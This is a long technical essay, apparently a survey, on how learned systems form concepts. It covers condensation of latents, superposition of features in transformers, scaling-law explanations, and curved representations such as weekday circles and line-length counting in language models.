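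For an image of two red squares on black, a good arrangement has a main program and four strings: one for the general idea of a red square, one for each particular square and one for the background. Printing one whole square takes the main program, the general string and the string for that square, which together are close to the shortest possible description. Printing a single red pixel takes the same three, so it scores poorly. As with the coin, the concept is worthwhile only for someone who asks about enough of the things it covers.

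The scheme fails for a long random string in which 70% of the digits are 1s. Ideally, the main program would record the 70%, and each digit would have its own short string. At that frequency a digit has an entropy of 0.88 bits, but a string can't be shorter than 1 bit, so recording the frequency saves no space. Even a flip of a coin that lands heads 99.999% of the time takes a whole bit to record, though its entropy is about 0.0002 bits. The arrangement can either leave out the frequency or pack several digits into each string. With packing, answering a question about one digit means reading the code for several, as in the weather station example.

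The essay mentions a remedy that Eisenstat may not have finished. The main program would assign probabilities to the other strings, and each string would count as −log₂ of its probability instead of its length. A 1 would then count as 0.51 bits and a 0 as 1.74, for an average of 0.88. According to the essay, this is cleaner but harder to work with, and often unnecessary because most useful concepts contain far more than one bit.

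The proof that two good arrangements agree is also less complete for strings. Researchers have sketched it for two particular layouts of latents but have not yet written out the general case, which may need another assumption.

Both versions ignore the time the clerks spend thinking. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine whether White can force a win from any position. A notebook of known endgame results would therefore be redundant by the theory's standards, although no clerk could work out most of those results from the rules. Many everyday concepts may save thinking rather than reading, as the endgame notebook and the moving objects in the Game of Life do.

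Because the score doesn't count thinking time, it also doesn't depend on how the information in a notebook is encoded. If a notebook took a year to decode, its score would be the same. Condensation therefore gives concepts that can be fetched separately, but it can't guarantee that anyone could read them easily once fetched.

### Storage against retrieval

The theory depends heavily on the rule that clerks must fetch every notebook with a matching tag, and *Condensation* acknowledges that this rule seems artificial. One could treat "What are tokens 1 and 2?" as a single question with its own notebook. If shelf space is unlimited, the best plan would then be to write a separate notebook for every possible combination of questions. Each would be as short as possible, and no two visitors would need to share anything.

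For three tokens, that takes seven notebooks containing 19 bits, compared with 4 bits when they share a topic. For twenty tokens with one shared topic, it takes 1,048,575 notebooks and about 11.5 million bits, compared with 21 bits. Even a small penalty on storage would therefore restore the shared topic, and in this example no question would require more retrieval.

The essay suggests building a theory on that trade-off. Compressing everything together is best if only storage matters, while compressing each answer separately is best if only retrieval matters. Useful abstractions might appear between these two extremes without the rule about tags, but nobody has yet proved this.

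The three bits in which each pair determines the third illustrate the trade-off between storage and reading that the new theory would have to address. If only the first two are stored, a question about the third requires reading both, whereas if all three are stored, a question about any single bit requires reading only that bit. If visitors ask about each bit equally often, storing the third saves an average of one third of a bit of reading per question, so it is worthwhile if storing a bit is given less than a third of the weight of reading a bit for one question. A clerk who was free to choose could also answer a question about all three bits from any two notebooks. The tag rule forbids this, so it makes storing all three look worse than it is.

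Retrieving knowledge takes extra effort for some predictors but not for others. It clearly does for a person who can keep only a few ideas in mind, and for a computer program that fetches records from a database. One commenter on the essay notes that some AI systems already keep memories as documents with tags or summaries. But an ordinary transformer multiplies each token's vector by nearly all of the network's weights, whatever the text is about. Arranging its knowledge so that a question needed fewer weights would save no time. The argument from easy retrieval is therefore weaker for such a network than for people, and any pressure towards separate concepts would have to come from somewhere else, such as the need to learn from limited data.

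### Data with structure at every scale

Almost perfect condensation works best when the scopes of different latents differ clearly in size or place. Eisenstat illustrates the difficulty with a picture of a tree. One latent could describe the tree's position and rough shape, and smaller ones could describe its branches. If the tree is much larger than any branch, one can see its rough shape without looking at any particular branch, so the two kinds of information can be separated. But if one limb makes up a third of the tree, one can't work out the overall shape without also learning about that limb.

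Counting observations is a crude measure here too. You learn less about a tree's shape from a thousand neighbouring points on one leaf than from fifty points scattered across the tree. Eisenstat has proposed requiring instead that every part of the latent's scope be within a certain distance of an observed point. The agreement theorem still applies, but someone has to choose the distance, and two people might choose differently.

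A random walk makes the problem precise. Suppose a walker starts at 0 and flips a fair coin at each of 1,024 steps to move one unit up or down, and the questions are about the walker's position at each step. Given the position at step 512, the positions before it are independent of the positions after it. We can therefore store that position in a notebook tagged with every step, split the two halves in the same way at steps 256 and 768, and continue until every position is stored. This scheme satisfies the independence conditions exactly.

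They hold just as well if the first cut is at step 400 and the later ones are at other uneven places. This second arrangement also stores the position at step 512, but in a notebook about a short stretch of the walk. Suppose we read only its notebooks for longer stretches, and the ones that cover step 512 have their cuts at steps 400, 700, 550, 475 and 510. The standard deviation of the position at step 512 is 22.6 before we read any of them, 10.6 after the first, and 1.4 after all five. So no single latent at a similar scale in the second arrangement matches the first arrangement's most important one, but the five together nearly determine it.

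Eisenstat expects this to be the general pattern for random walks, with each latent in one good arrangement being a function of a few latents in the other and no one-to-one match between them. If so, two people could both understand the walk very well without sharing a list of concepts. They could translate between their descriptions, but a single term in one would become a short phrase in the other. It remains open whether few-to-one is the best possible result, and which other ways of dividing up a random walk it covers.

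Neither arrangement comes close to a perfect conditioned score. In the arrangement that starts at step 512, a question about the position at step 3 carries the tags of ten notebooks, from the notebook for the whole walk down to the one for step 3. Reading these notebooks takes about 28 bits, while the answer has an entropy of 1.8 bits. The random walk satisfies the independence conditions but badly fails the requirement that a few answers determine each latent.

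The Ising model, a standard model of magnetism, is harder still. It is a grid of sites that each point up or down, with neighbours tending to point the same way. At high temperatures the sites point nearly at random, and at low temperatures almost all of them point the same way. Near a critical temperature in between, the grid has large regions of up and down. These contain smaller islands of the opposite kind, which contain smaller islands again, and the shapes are similar at every size.

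Physicists describe such a grid with coarse-grained variables, for example by replacing each block of nine sites with its majority direction, then grouping the blocks into larger blocks. This procedure, a form of renormalisation, produces something much like a set of latents with nested scopes. But starting the blocks one site further to the left, or summarising them by a different rule, gives other variables that seem equally good. Nobody yet knows what the agreement theorem implies about two such schemes, or whether their variables match few-to-one as in the random walk. Separating two regions of a grid also takes a whole line of sites, whereas one number separates the two sides of a cut in the walk.

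The answer matters beyond magnets because ordinary scenes also have structure at many scales, from a wood to a tree to a leaf. Eisenstat sees reasons to think that the colours of the points in such a scene will often lack an almost perfect condensation, even under the distance-based condition.

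## Superposition: more features than dimensions

A transformer has only one vector for each token at each layer. A full description of a word in its context could include far more features than the vector has numbers. These features might include whether the sentence is French, sarcastic or part of a contract. The usual explanation of how one vector can represent them all is superposition, in which features have slightly overlapping directions.

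### Concepts as directions

That account depends on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions. In the best-known example, subtracting the word vector for "queen" from the one for "king" gives nearly the same result as subtracting the vector for "woman" from the one for "man".

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak form, that some are. Researchers have found counterexamples to the strong form, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle. The weak form is very hard to refute, because showing that one feature is not a direction does not rule out others that are. Results can also depend on which feature researchers look for. The survey describes a network trained on records of the board game Othello.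 Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white were right 62% to 75% of the time, while probes for whether it belonged to the player or the opponent were right 99% of the time.

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, show how next-token training can produce such directions. In their model, a text and the token after it both depend on a list of yes-or-no concepts. The text "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but leaves its gender open, so either "king" or "queen" can follow. A language model turns the text x into a vector f(x), has a vector g(y) for each token y, and gives y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Therefore

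ln [P(king | x) / P(queen | x)] = f(x) · (g(king) − g(queen))

Suppose the odds of the male word to the female word are the same in every text that leaves gender open, and for every pair of words that differ only in gender. Then g(king) − g(queen) and g(man) − g(woman) have the same inner product with f(x) for every such text x. The two differences must therefore be equal, except for a component orthogonal to all of these text vectors.

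The assumption about odds is strong, but a second theorem avoids it by considering texts that determine the gender. After such a text, one word of each pair should have a probability of zero. The formula approaches zero only as the gap between the two words' scores grows without limit, so gradient descent keeps lengthening the difference between their vectors. In a simplified version of the training problem, all the differences for one concept end up pointing in the same direction.

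Jiang and colleagues also trained models on simulated data with three to seven concepts. The average cosine between the differences for one concept was at least 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. In the language model LLaMA-2, they found the predicted alignment, but it was weaker.

The proof starts from yes-or-no concepts, so it can't show that concepts must be discrete-valued. It does support separability, because the same direction represents gender whatever the values of the other concepts. Lee and colleagues point out that the proof covers only the last layer, where the model uses the vectors to score tokens directly.

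### Two features in one number

Jiang and colleagues usually gave the network one dimension per concept in their simulations. Language models seem to need many more features than they have dimensions. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) mentions a search that found about twelve million interpretable features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet using sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding feature directions. The researchers who ran the search thought they had probably missed most of the features.

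Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic made superposition the standard explanation with *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained small networks to compress a list of features into a shorter list of numbers and then reconstruct the original. The output units were ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero.

In the simplest case, a network stores two features in one number, the first as a positive value and the second as a negative one. If only one feature is active, a pair of ReLUs reads both correctly, because the inactive feature's ReLU gets a negative input and outputs zero. If both are active with equal strength, they cancel and both ReLUs output zero.

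This works best when the features rarely occur together. If each is independently active 1% of the time, both are active on only one input in 10,000, so the network nearly doubles its capacity with very little interference. If each is active half the time, both are active on a quarter of all inputs. When features were frequently active, the toy networks gave the most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When features were sparse, the networks stored more of them than they had dimensions, arranging them in opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a phase in between, in which directions already overlap but the network still drops some features.

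The ReLU is essential here. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a purely linear readout of the same number of features leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks, but were much less sure that the triangles and pentagons would. Their main evidence was that many neurons in real networks respond to several unrelated things. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as Shi and colleagues explain, such neurons also appear when a network has more dimensions than it needs, and when it stores features in perpendicular directions that don't line up with single neurons.

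### How much the features interfere

Large networks can use a cruder method than careful geometry, because random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Suppose each feature j has a random direction wⱼ of length 1 and a value fⱼ, which is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if not. The stored vector is h = Σ fⱼwⱼ. Multiplying it by the direction of feature i gives

wᵢ · h = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ), summed over all j other than i

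The first term is the right answer and the sum is interference. In d dimensions, the overlap wᵢ·wⱼ of two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. If k features are active, the sum has about k such terms with random signs, so its standard deviation is about √k · 1/√d, or

interference ≈ √(k/d)

*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same estimate, which is 0.1 for 1,000 dimensions and 10 active features. A reading of an active feature is then typically between 0.9 and 1.1, and a reading of an inactive one between −0.1 and 0.1.

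The total number of stored features doesn't appear in the formula and matters only because each additional feature is another chance for a reading to be wrong. Suppose the network stores a million features and counts a feature as active when its reading exceeds 0.5. An inactive feature exceeds that threshold only if the interference is more than five standard deviations, which happens about three times in ten million, or about 0.3 false positives per input. Raising the threshold to 0.6 cuts the total number of errors to about 0.001 per input, because inactive features far outnumber active ones.

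One can also work out how many dimensions are needed. The largest of m random errors is typically about √(2 ln m) standard deviations, and keeping it below one half requires

d > 8k · ln m

With 10 features active at once, representing a million features takes about 1,100 dimensions, and representing a billion takes about 1,700. Superposition depends on this sparsity, because with 1,000 features active at once in 1,000 dimensions, the interference is 1, as large as the signal.

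These figures describe typical inputs. If the overlaps of ten active features all have the same sign, they add up to about 0.32 instead of partly cancelling. Shi and colleagues report that for a linear readout to be accurate for every combination of k active features, the width must grow almost as fast as k². A decoder that searches for a small set of features to explain the vector needs a width roughly proportional to k, but the search takes extra computation.

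Superposed features can therefore be separated only approximately. In 1,000 dimensions, adding wᵢ to the vector to switch on feature i also shifts the reading of every other feature by about 0.03. One such change does little harm, but a thousand would swamp the signal.

### Computing with superposed features

A predictor must also combine its features into new ones. For example, it may need to detect that a text is both French and a contract, which is the logical AND of two features. A single ReLU can compute this as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise. Computing the AND of every pair of 1,000 features this way takes 499,500 neurons, one per pair.

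Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, show that far fewer neurons can be enough. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, so that it fires if at least two features in its subset are active. They read the AND of two features by averaging the outputs of all the neurons connected to both. If both features are active, all these neurons fire. Otherwise, other active features may make some of them fire, but only a few, because few features are active at once. When the inputs are themselves in superposition, about √m neurons are enough to compute the ANDs of all pairs of m features, apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for accuracy.

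The logarithmic factors can be enormous. When each input has its own unit, the number of neurons the construction needs grows only as the eighth power of log m. For a million features, Shi and colleagues put that power at about 2.5 × 10¹⁰, while one neuron per pair would take 5 × 10¹¹, only twenty times as many. The theorem describes what happens as m grows without limit and gives little information about networks of realistic size.

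Interference would also grow from one such layer to the next, so Hänni and colleagues alternate these layers with ones that correct errors by pushing each feature back towards 0 or 1. With this correction, a network of width d can imitate a logical circuit of width about d^1.5, although they only sketch the argument. The correction does the same job as von Neumann's restoring stages, and it relies on the features being yes-or-no facts, because a feature that could take any value would have no fixed values to round to. Long computations in superposition therefore provide a reason for discrete values that storage alone doesn't. Hänni and colleagues leave continuous features as an open problem.

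Language models show some evidence of such correction. Hänni and colleagues cite as weak support an experiment in which small changes to GPT-2's vectors barely affected its output. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) mentions a more recent study that found signs of error correction for specific features.

Adler and Shavit prove a lower limit on the number of neurons by counting. Suppose a single network design must be able to compute any list of m ANDs, given the right weights. The same m ANDs can be listed in m! orders, and each order needs its own setting of the weights. The weights must therefore contain at least log₂(m!) bits, or roughly m · log₂ m. A layer of n neurons that all connect to n others has n² weights, so for a few layers with a fixed number of bits per weight, n must be at least about √(m log m). The limit has the same form if the network may make some mistakes.

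For m = 1 million features, log₂(m!) is about 18.5 million bits, which fit into one square layer of about 1,500 neurons with 8-bit weights. This is close to the 1,100 dimensions needed for storage. For a billion features, the same calculation gives about 60,000 neurons, while storage needs only 1,700 dimensions. So a network can store exponentially many features in n neurons, but compute only about n²/log n of them.

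Adler and Shavit also describe a network that comes close to the limit, computes its outputs exactly and can be chained to any depth. The basic version allows only two active features at once, and the resources needed to allow k rise with k · 2ᵏ. The table leaves out logarithmic factors and applies when the number of active features is small and fixed.

| Task | Neurons or dimensions |
|---|---|
| Store which of m features are active | log m |
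| Make every AND of m superposed features readable | √m |
| Imitate a deep logical circuit of width m | m^(2/3) |
| Compute any chosen list of m ANDs | √m |

The second row is consistent with the lower limit, which applies to a design that can produce any list of ANDs on demand. Hänni and colleagues compute one fixed collection of ANDs, and the neuron count leaves out the separate readout that each one still needs. A design covered by the limit would need far more than √m neurons to compute the roughly m²/2 ANDs of m features.

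Li and colleagues give more exact figures for reading all the ANDs from one vector of random directions, again with a separate readout unit for each. For 10 active features out of a million, their formulas give about 1,400 to 2,600 dimensions, depending on the choice of threshold and the definition of success. Making every output correct on nearly all inputs takes fewer dimensions than bringing the average number of errors close to zero, because many ANDs share a feature. One bad reading can therefore cause many errors at once, and a few rare inputs can dominate the average.

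### Do trained networks compute this way?

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The main test case for whether it does comes from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), by Dan Braun and colleagues. A network with 50 neurons had to output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. It had a lower error than a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the other 50, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Braun and colleagues already suspected that this might not be the same as computation in superposition.

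*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) gives another explanation. The original network first spread its inputs over overlapping random directions, and a connection that bypassed the neurons carried some of the overlap into the output. The neurons could therefore lower the error by correcting this accidental mixing of inputs. The advantage disappeared when Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixing, and also when they trained a network with the mixing and then continued training without it.

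In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) kept the mixing out but changed the penalty for errors from the square to the fourth power. Suppose a network can either get half its outputs right and be off by 1 on the rest, or be off by 0.7 on all of them. The average squared error is nearly the same, at 0.50 and 0.49. The average fourth power is 0.50 in the first case and 0.24 in the second, so the second is clearly better under the fourth-power penalty.

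With the new penalty, the network handled all 100 inputs about equally well, and its loss was 28 times lower than that of a network that ignores half of them. Each input used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve inputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then moved the activity caused by one input onto the neurons used by another. For every pair they tested, the strongest output switched to the one for the second input. This is good evidence that this network computes in superposition, because they changed the network's activity instead of only reading it, and because Heimersheim had also worked on the paper that rejected the earlier claim.

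The result still concerns one layer and a very simple task. Language models train on log loss, which is neither of these penalties. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studied networks trained to compute every AND and found that they spread each computation over as many neurons as possible, unlike the sparse constructions in the theory.

Probes can't settle this either. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes all the ANDs of its inputs readable by a linear probe, so a successful probe for "French and a contract" may be detecting a by-product that no later layer uses.

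### Two explanations of scaling laws

A language model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows, roughly as a power of its size. Theorists have derived this *scaling law* both from discrete units of skill and from superposition, so we can't infer from the law alone whether a model's concepts are discrete or overlapping.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that prediction depends on a long list of skills, which they call quanta. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and learns the most frequently useful ones first. Suppose the k-th quantum is useful on a share of the data proportional to k^(−(1+α)). A network that has learned the first n still loses on all the others, and adding up their shares gives

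excess loss ∝ n^(−α)

If every quantum takes the same number of weights, the excess loss also falls in proportion to the number of weights raised to the power −α. With α = 0.4, a network with ten times as many weights has 40% of the excess loss. Under the theory, if a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn a quantum, the excess loss falls in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power −α/(1+α), or −0.29 here.

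Michaud and colleagues tested this on 500 artificial subtasks of decreasing frequency. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the number of "on" bits among three particular bits was odd or even. The networks learned each subtask rather suddenly, but the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly. In Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes, predictions of a few tokens improved suddenly at one model size. Predictions of most tokens improved at several sizes, which Michaud and colleagues interpret as several quanta affecting the same token.

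Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, explain the scaling of loss by interference between features. They trained toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues and varied how strongly the features overlapped. With little overlap, a network stored the most frequent features and dropped the rest, so the loss followed the same law as for quanta. With strong overlap, it represented every feature, and the loss came from interference. The squared interference is about k/d, where k is the number of active features and d is the network's width, so the loss should be proportional to k and inversely proportional to d. Both predictions held approximately, and the dependence on width hardly changed with the features' frequencies unless frequency dropped very steeply from the most common features to the rarest.

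Across four families of language models, the part of the loss that depends on model size scaled as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted −1. But Liu and colleagues treated vocabulary tokens as the features and measured overlaps only in the final matrix that scores them. Shi and colleagues point out that this doesn't identify what causes the loss to fall in the rest of the network.

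Published scaling curves can't distinguish between the two explanations. The quanta theory doesn't fix α in advance, so it can match any exponent for model size. The measured exponent also depends on how the curve is fitted. Michaud and colleagues report an exponent of 0.083 for loss against the number of weights in Pythia. The exponent Liu and colleagues report for width converts to about 0.36 on the same scale, because the number of weights grows roughly as the width to the power 2.5. Liu and colleagues also subtract a constant for the loss that no model can avoid, which probably explains most of the gap. For example, if 1.7 of a total loss of 2.5 is unavoidable and the remaining 0.8 falls with an exponent of 0.36, ten times as many weights bring the total down to 2.05. Fitting the same two points without the constant gives an exponent of 0.086.

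The link between data and size is a better test, and it counts against the original quanta theory. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory usually predicts slower improvement during training than researchers observe. The same paper proposes an alternative that fits better and still assumes discrete skills, but changes the rule for the order and speed of learning. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives quanta from the structure of data and suggests that networks learn many of them gradually and in parallel. Smooth improvement on a token therefore doesn't disprove discrete skills. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses quanta to explain why a larger model helps less when there is little distinct text to train on, a question that Liu and colleagues didn't study.

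A more direct experiment would make networks narrower and deeper while keeping the number of weights fixed. The narrower networks should do worse if interference is the main cause of the loss, but about as well if only the number of weights limits how many quanta fit. Depth also affects which computations a network can perform, so the experiment would need to include several tasks to be convincing.

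The two explanations are also compatible. A quantum is discrete in that a network either has learned it or has not, but this doesn't determine where the network stores it. A network could learn skills one at a time and store them all in overlapping directions.

### Many search paths in one vector

Language models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They normally choose one token at each step. In a *continuous* chain of thought, the model instead feeds its final vector back in as the next input, so it doesn't have to commit to a single token.

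*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025), by Zhu and colleagues, studies this on a search problem. The input is a network of nodes joined by one-way links, and the task is to decide whether a path leads from a given start to a given target. If each node links to two new ones, the search has reached 31 nodes after four steps, including the start. A chain of ordinary tokens that names one node at a time may have to list most of them. A continuous thought can be the sum of the vectors for all the nodes reached so far, and each further step adds every node one link away. By the estimate above, 31 equally weighted nodes in 1,000 dimensions interfere with a reading by about 0.18.

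Zhu and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can solve the problem with as many continuous thoughts as there are links between the two connected nodes furthest apart. The best known construction with ordinary tokens takes on the order of n² steps for n nodes, but that doesn't prove that ordinary tokens need that many.

Like a belief state, the vector in this search represents several possibilities at once. If 0 and 3 have nearly perpendicular directions, the vector can record that a number is one or the other, which it couldn't do with binary digits.

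Zhu and colleagues compared each continuous thought in trained models with the vectors of all the nodes. Thoughts were much more similar to nodes within reach than to others, and most similar to those at the edge of the search. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) uses a simplified model to analyse why training leads to this. The extra weight the model gives to links it has just found stays limited during training, so it follows those links without putting all its weight on one path.

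Later tests on language models were less encouraging. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) found signs of superposed search only in models trained from scratch for continuous thoughts. Models first trained on ordinary text either settled on one candidate or used a shortcut that made the search unnecessary. According to the paper, this is because ordinary training teaches a model to commit to a single token. Among the models trained from scratch, success depended on vector width rather than the number of layers, as one would expect if interference limited the search.

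Continuous thoughts can also carry small errors from one step to the next, because each vector is fed back as input. Choosing a token removes such errors, much as rounding does in a digital circuit. The errors may do little harm in the search problem because its answer is yes or no and its chains are short.

### The list behind the overlap

Superposition is the best-developed alternative to the idea that concepts are localised, with each having its own place in a network. Its standard model is incompatible only with that idea. The model represents a network's activation vector as a sum over a list of features, h = Σ fⱼwⱼ, where fⱼ is the value of feature j and wⱼ is its direction. Each feature is reusable because its direction is the same on every input, and approximately separable because one can read or change it with little effect on the others. Its value can be continuous or discrete.

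Evidence for superposition is therefore not evidence against separate concepts. Liu and colleagues' theory, in which features overlap strongly, starts with a numbered list of features, just as the theory of quanta starts with a numbered list of skills. Shi and colleagues make superposition's dependence on separate features explicit by defining it only for features that already have directions.

With enough directions to choose from, one can write each vector in almost any set as a sum of a few directions, even if the vectors come from a network that has no list of features. For example, the two coordinates of a belief about the Bloch Walk don't stand for two concepts, and one could describe the same disc with any number of directions around its edge. To show that a network has a list of features, one would need evidence that it uses those particular directions, as in the experiment that moved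 activity from one input's neurons to another's.

Sparsity is also an assumption. Hänni and colleagues say it is an open question whether even a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse. If many features are active on most inputs, k is large, and random directions would no longer keep the features distinguishable.

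## Curved and context-dependent representations

A network represents some quantities with several coordinates that are meaningful only together, so a list of features with one direction each can't describe them. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for such cases. A group of coordinates is *reducible* if some choice of axes splits it into two parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or that are never active together, as when each breed of dog has its own direction. Otherwise it is *irreducible*.

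A circle is irreducible because, however the axes are rotated, its two coordinates are not independent and both are nonzero at most points. For example, if a point on a circle of radius 1 has a horizontal coordinate of 1, its vertical coordinate must be 0.

Engels and colleagues searched two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, for irreducible features. In both, they found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in circles, in calendar order. They found few other shapes they could interpret.

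To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 such questions correctly, and 125 of 144 about months. They then moved the representation of the day to another day's point on the circle and set everything else in that token's vector to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about that other day. But having a circle doesn't prove that a model uses it, since GPT-2 has one too and answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly.

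### Counting characters along a curve

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) trace a longer computation, which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width. Suppose the width is 50 characters and the current line has 42. Counting the space before the word, "tin" would bring the line to 46 characters and fit, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should predict a line break. The model receives only tokens, so it has to work out the number of characters itself.

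It does so in five steps:

1. Attention heads in the first two layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. The average vectors for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance.
2. At each line break, the model records the length of the line that has just ended, on a second curve.
3. Other attention heads rotate one curve against the other to detect when the count is approaching the width.
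4. Several such heads respond most strongly at different distances from the end of the line. One of them gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but their sum tells all the distances apart.
5. The model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't.

The third step depends on the curve. In a simplified version with a single circle, a count of i sits at angle iθ and a width of k at angle kθ. If a head rotates the count by mθ and takes the inner product of the two vectors, the result is

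score = cos((k − i − m)θ)

The score is highest when exactly m characters remain, whatever the line width. If the model stored each number as a length along a line, the inner product would be a multiple of i × k, which grows with either number and so would not peak at the right difference. In the real model, the vectors for matching counts and widths initially have a cosine of at most about 0.25. One head's transformation raises this to nearly 1 for pairs that differ by a fixed amount specific to that head.

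To test the account, Gurnee and colleagues changed the model's representation of the count at the end of the "aluminum" example. They subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average vector for a different one, changing only the six dimensions that contain the curve. This was enough to control whether the model broke the line. Deleting those dimensions made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break.

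An ordinary linear probe would have missed most of this. A single direction predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, so a researcher could easily conclude that the model stores the count along a straight line.

### Why a curve can be the better code

A code for 150 counts has to keep neighbouring counts far enough apart to be distinguished despite noise. It should also use few dimensions and avoid very long vectors, which cause trouble in a transformer because its layers rescale their inputs. The table compares four codes whose vectors have length at most 1.

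| Code for 150 counts | Dimensions | Distance between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| One perpendicular direction per count | 150 | 1.41 |
| Points on a line from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.013 |
| Points on one circle | 2 | 0.042 |
| Two circles, one turning ten times as fast | 4 | 0.30 |

The last code works like the hands of a clock. The slow circle gives the rough position and the fast circle gives the fine position, so two extra dimensions make neighbours about seven times easier to separate than on a single circle. The model's curve also gains precision by bending through extra dimensions, although it doesn't close on itself.

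The fast circle returns to the same point every 15 counts, so two counts 15 apart have a cosine of 0.90, while two counts 7 apart have a cosine of about zero. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in Claude's vectors, where similarity falls with distance and then partly recovers. They call it ringing. It also appeared when they simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, with each point attracting its near neighbours and repelling the rest. Ringing is the interference in superposition, described geometrically.

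A list of features also describes the curve fairly well. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55. Two or three are active at a time, and combining them closely reproduces the curve. But the ranges overlap, so the features mark positions along a continuum more than they sort line lengths into ten categories. The curve also gives a shorter explanation, because a single rotation replaces many separate interactions between features.

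### A ring with seven stops

A curve through the seven days of the week doesn't show that the points between them mean anything. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that they do. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" moved the representation towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea further in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B.

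They found the same shifts, but explicit clock times moved a day by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Gupta and colleagues then pushed the day's vector halfway to the next day in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along the difference between "late" and "early", a direction outside the ring, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

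The places between days on the ring don't seem to represent uncertainty about which day is meant. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the vectors stayed near one day's direction and moved towards the centre of the ring as the odds became more even. If the model had averaged the points for Monday and Tuesday, an even chance of either would have put the vector halfway between them.

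Moving steadily around the ring at an early layer also changed the later layers in steps, slowly near each day and rapidly between days. In an earlier study, the same movement near the output changed the predictions smoothly. Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to the layers in between, which do not process a change made near the output.

They conclude that the model has seven discrete states arranged in a circle. The steps are the weakest part of the evidence, because researchers don't yet fully understand why networks have such stable regions, and the scores for the seven weekday tokens account for much of the effect. The days of the week are also discrete themselves, so the results might differ for colours or temperatures.

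The circle has a simpler explanation. Suppose the similarity between the contexts in which two days appear depends only on how many days apart they are, and falls as that number grows. The best two-dimensional summary of those similarities is then a circle, even though the data contain only seven words. Gupta and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 that trace such shapes to regularities in the training data, and another that found circles the model did not use for its calculation. The shape of a representation is therefore weak evidence about whether the concept takes discrete values.

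### Words that the prompt rearranges

The days of the week keep their order in most texts, but a prompt can give a word a new role. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. A random walk moved from each word to a neighbour, and Llama-3.1-8B received only the resulting sequence. To predict the next word, the model had to learn which words were neighbours.

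Park and colleagues averaged each word's vectors over the latest 50 tokens and measured how well the averages fitted the grid:

energy = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², summed over neighbouring words i and j

The energy fell as the walk got longer, and the two main dimensions of the vectors came to resemble the grid. In a similar experiment with a ring, "apple" and "orange" were still close together at layer 6, but by layer 26 they were on nearly opposite sides, matching their positions on the ring. Accuracy began to rise steeply shortly after the energy reached its minimum.

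The model's accuracy rose slowly at first and then much faster, and no simple rule for copying neighbours it had already seen matched this pattern. By comparison, in a ring of 50 words, a perfect copier would have seen any given word with a probability of 87% after 100 words, according to the formula that Park and colleagues use.

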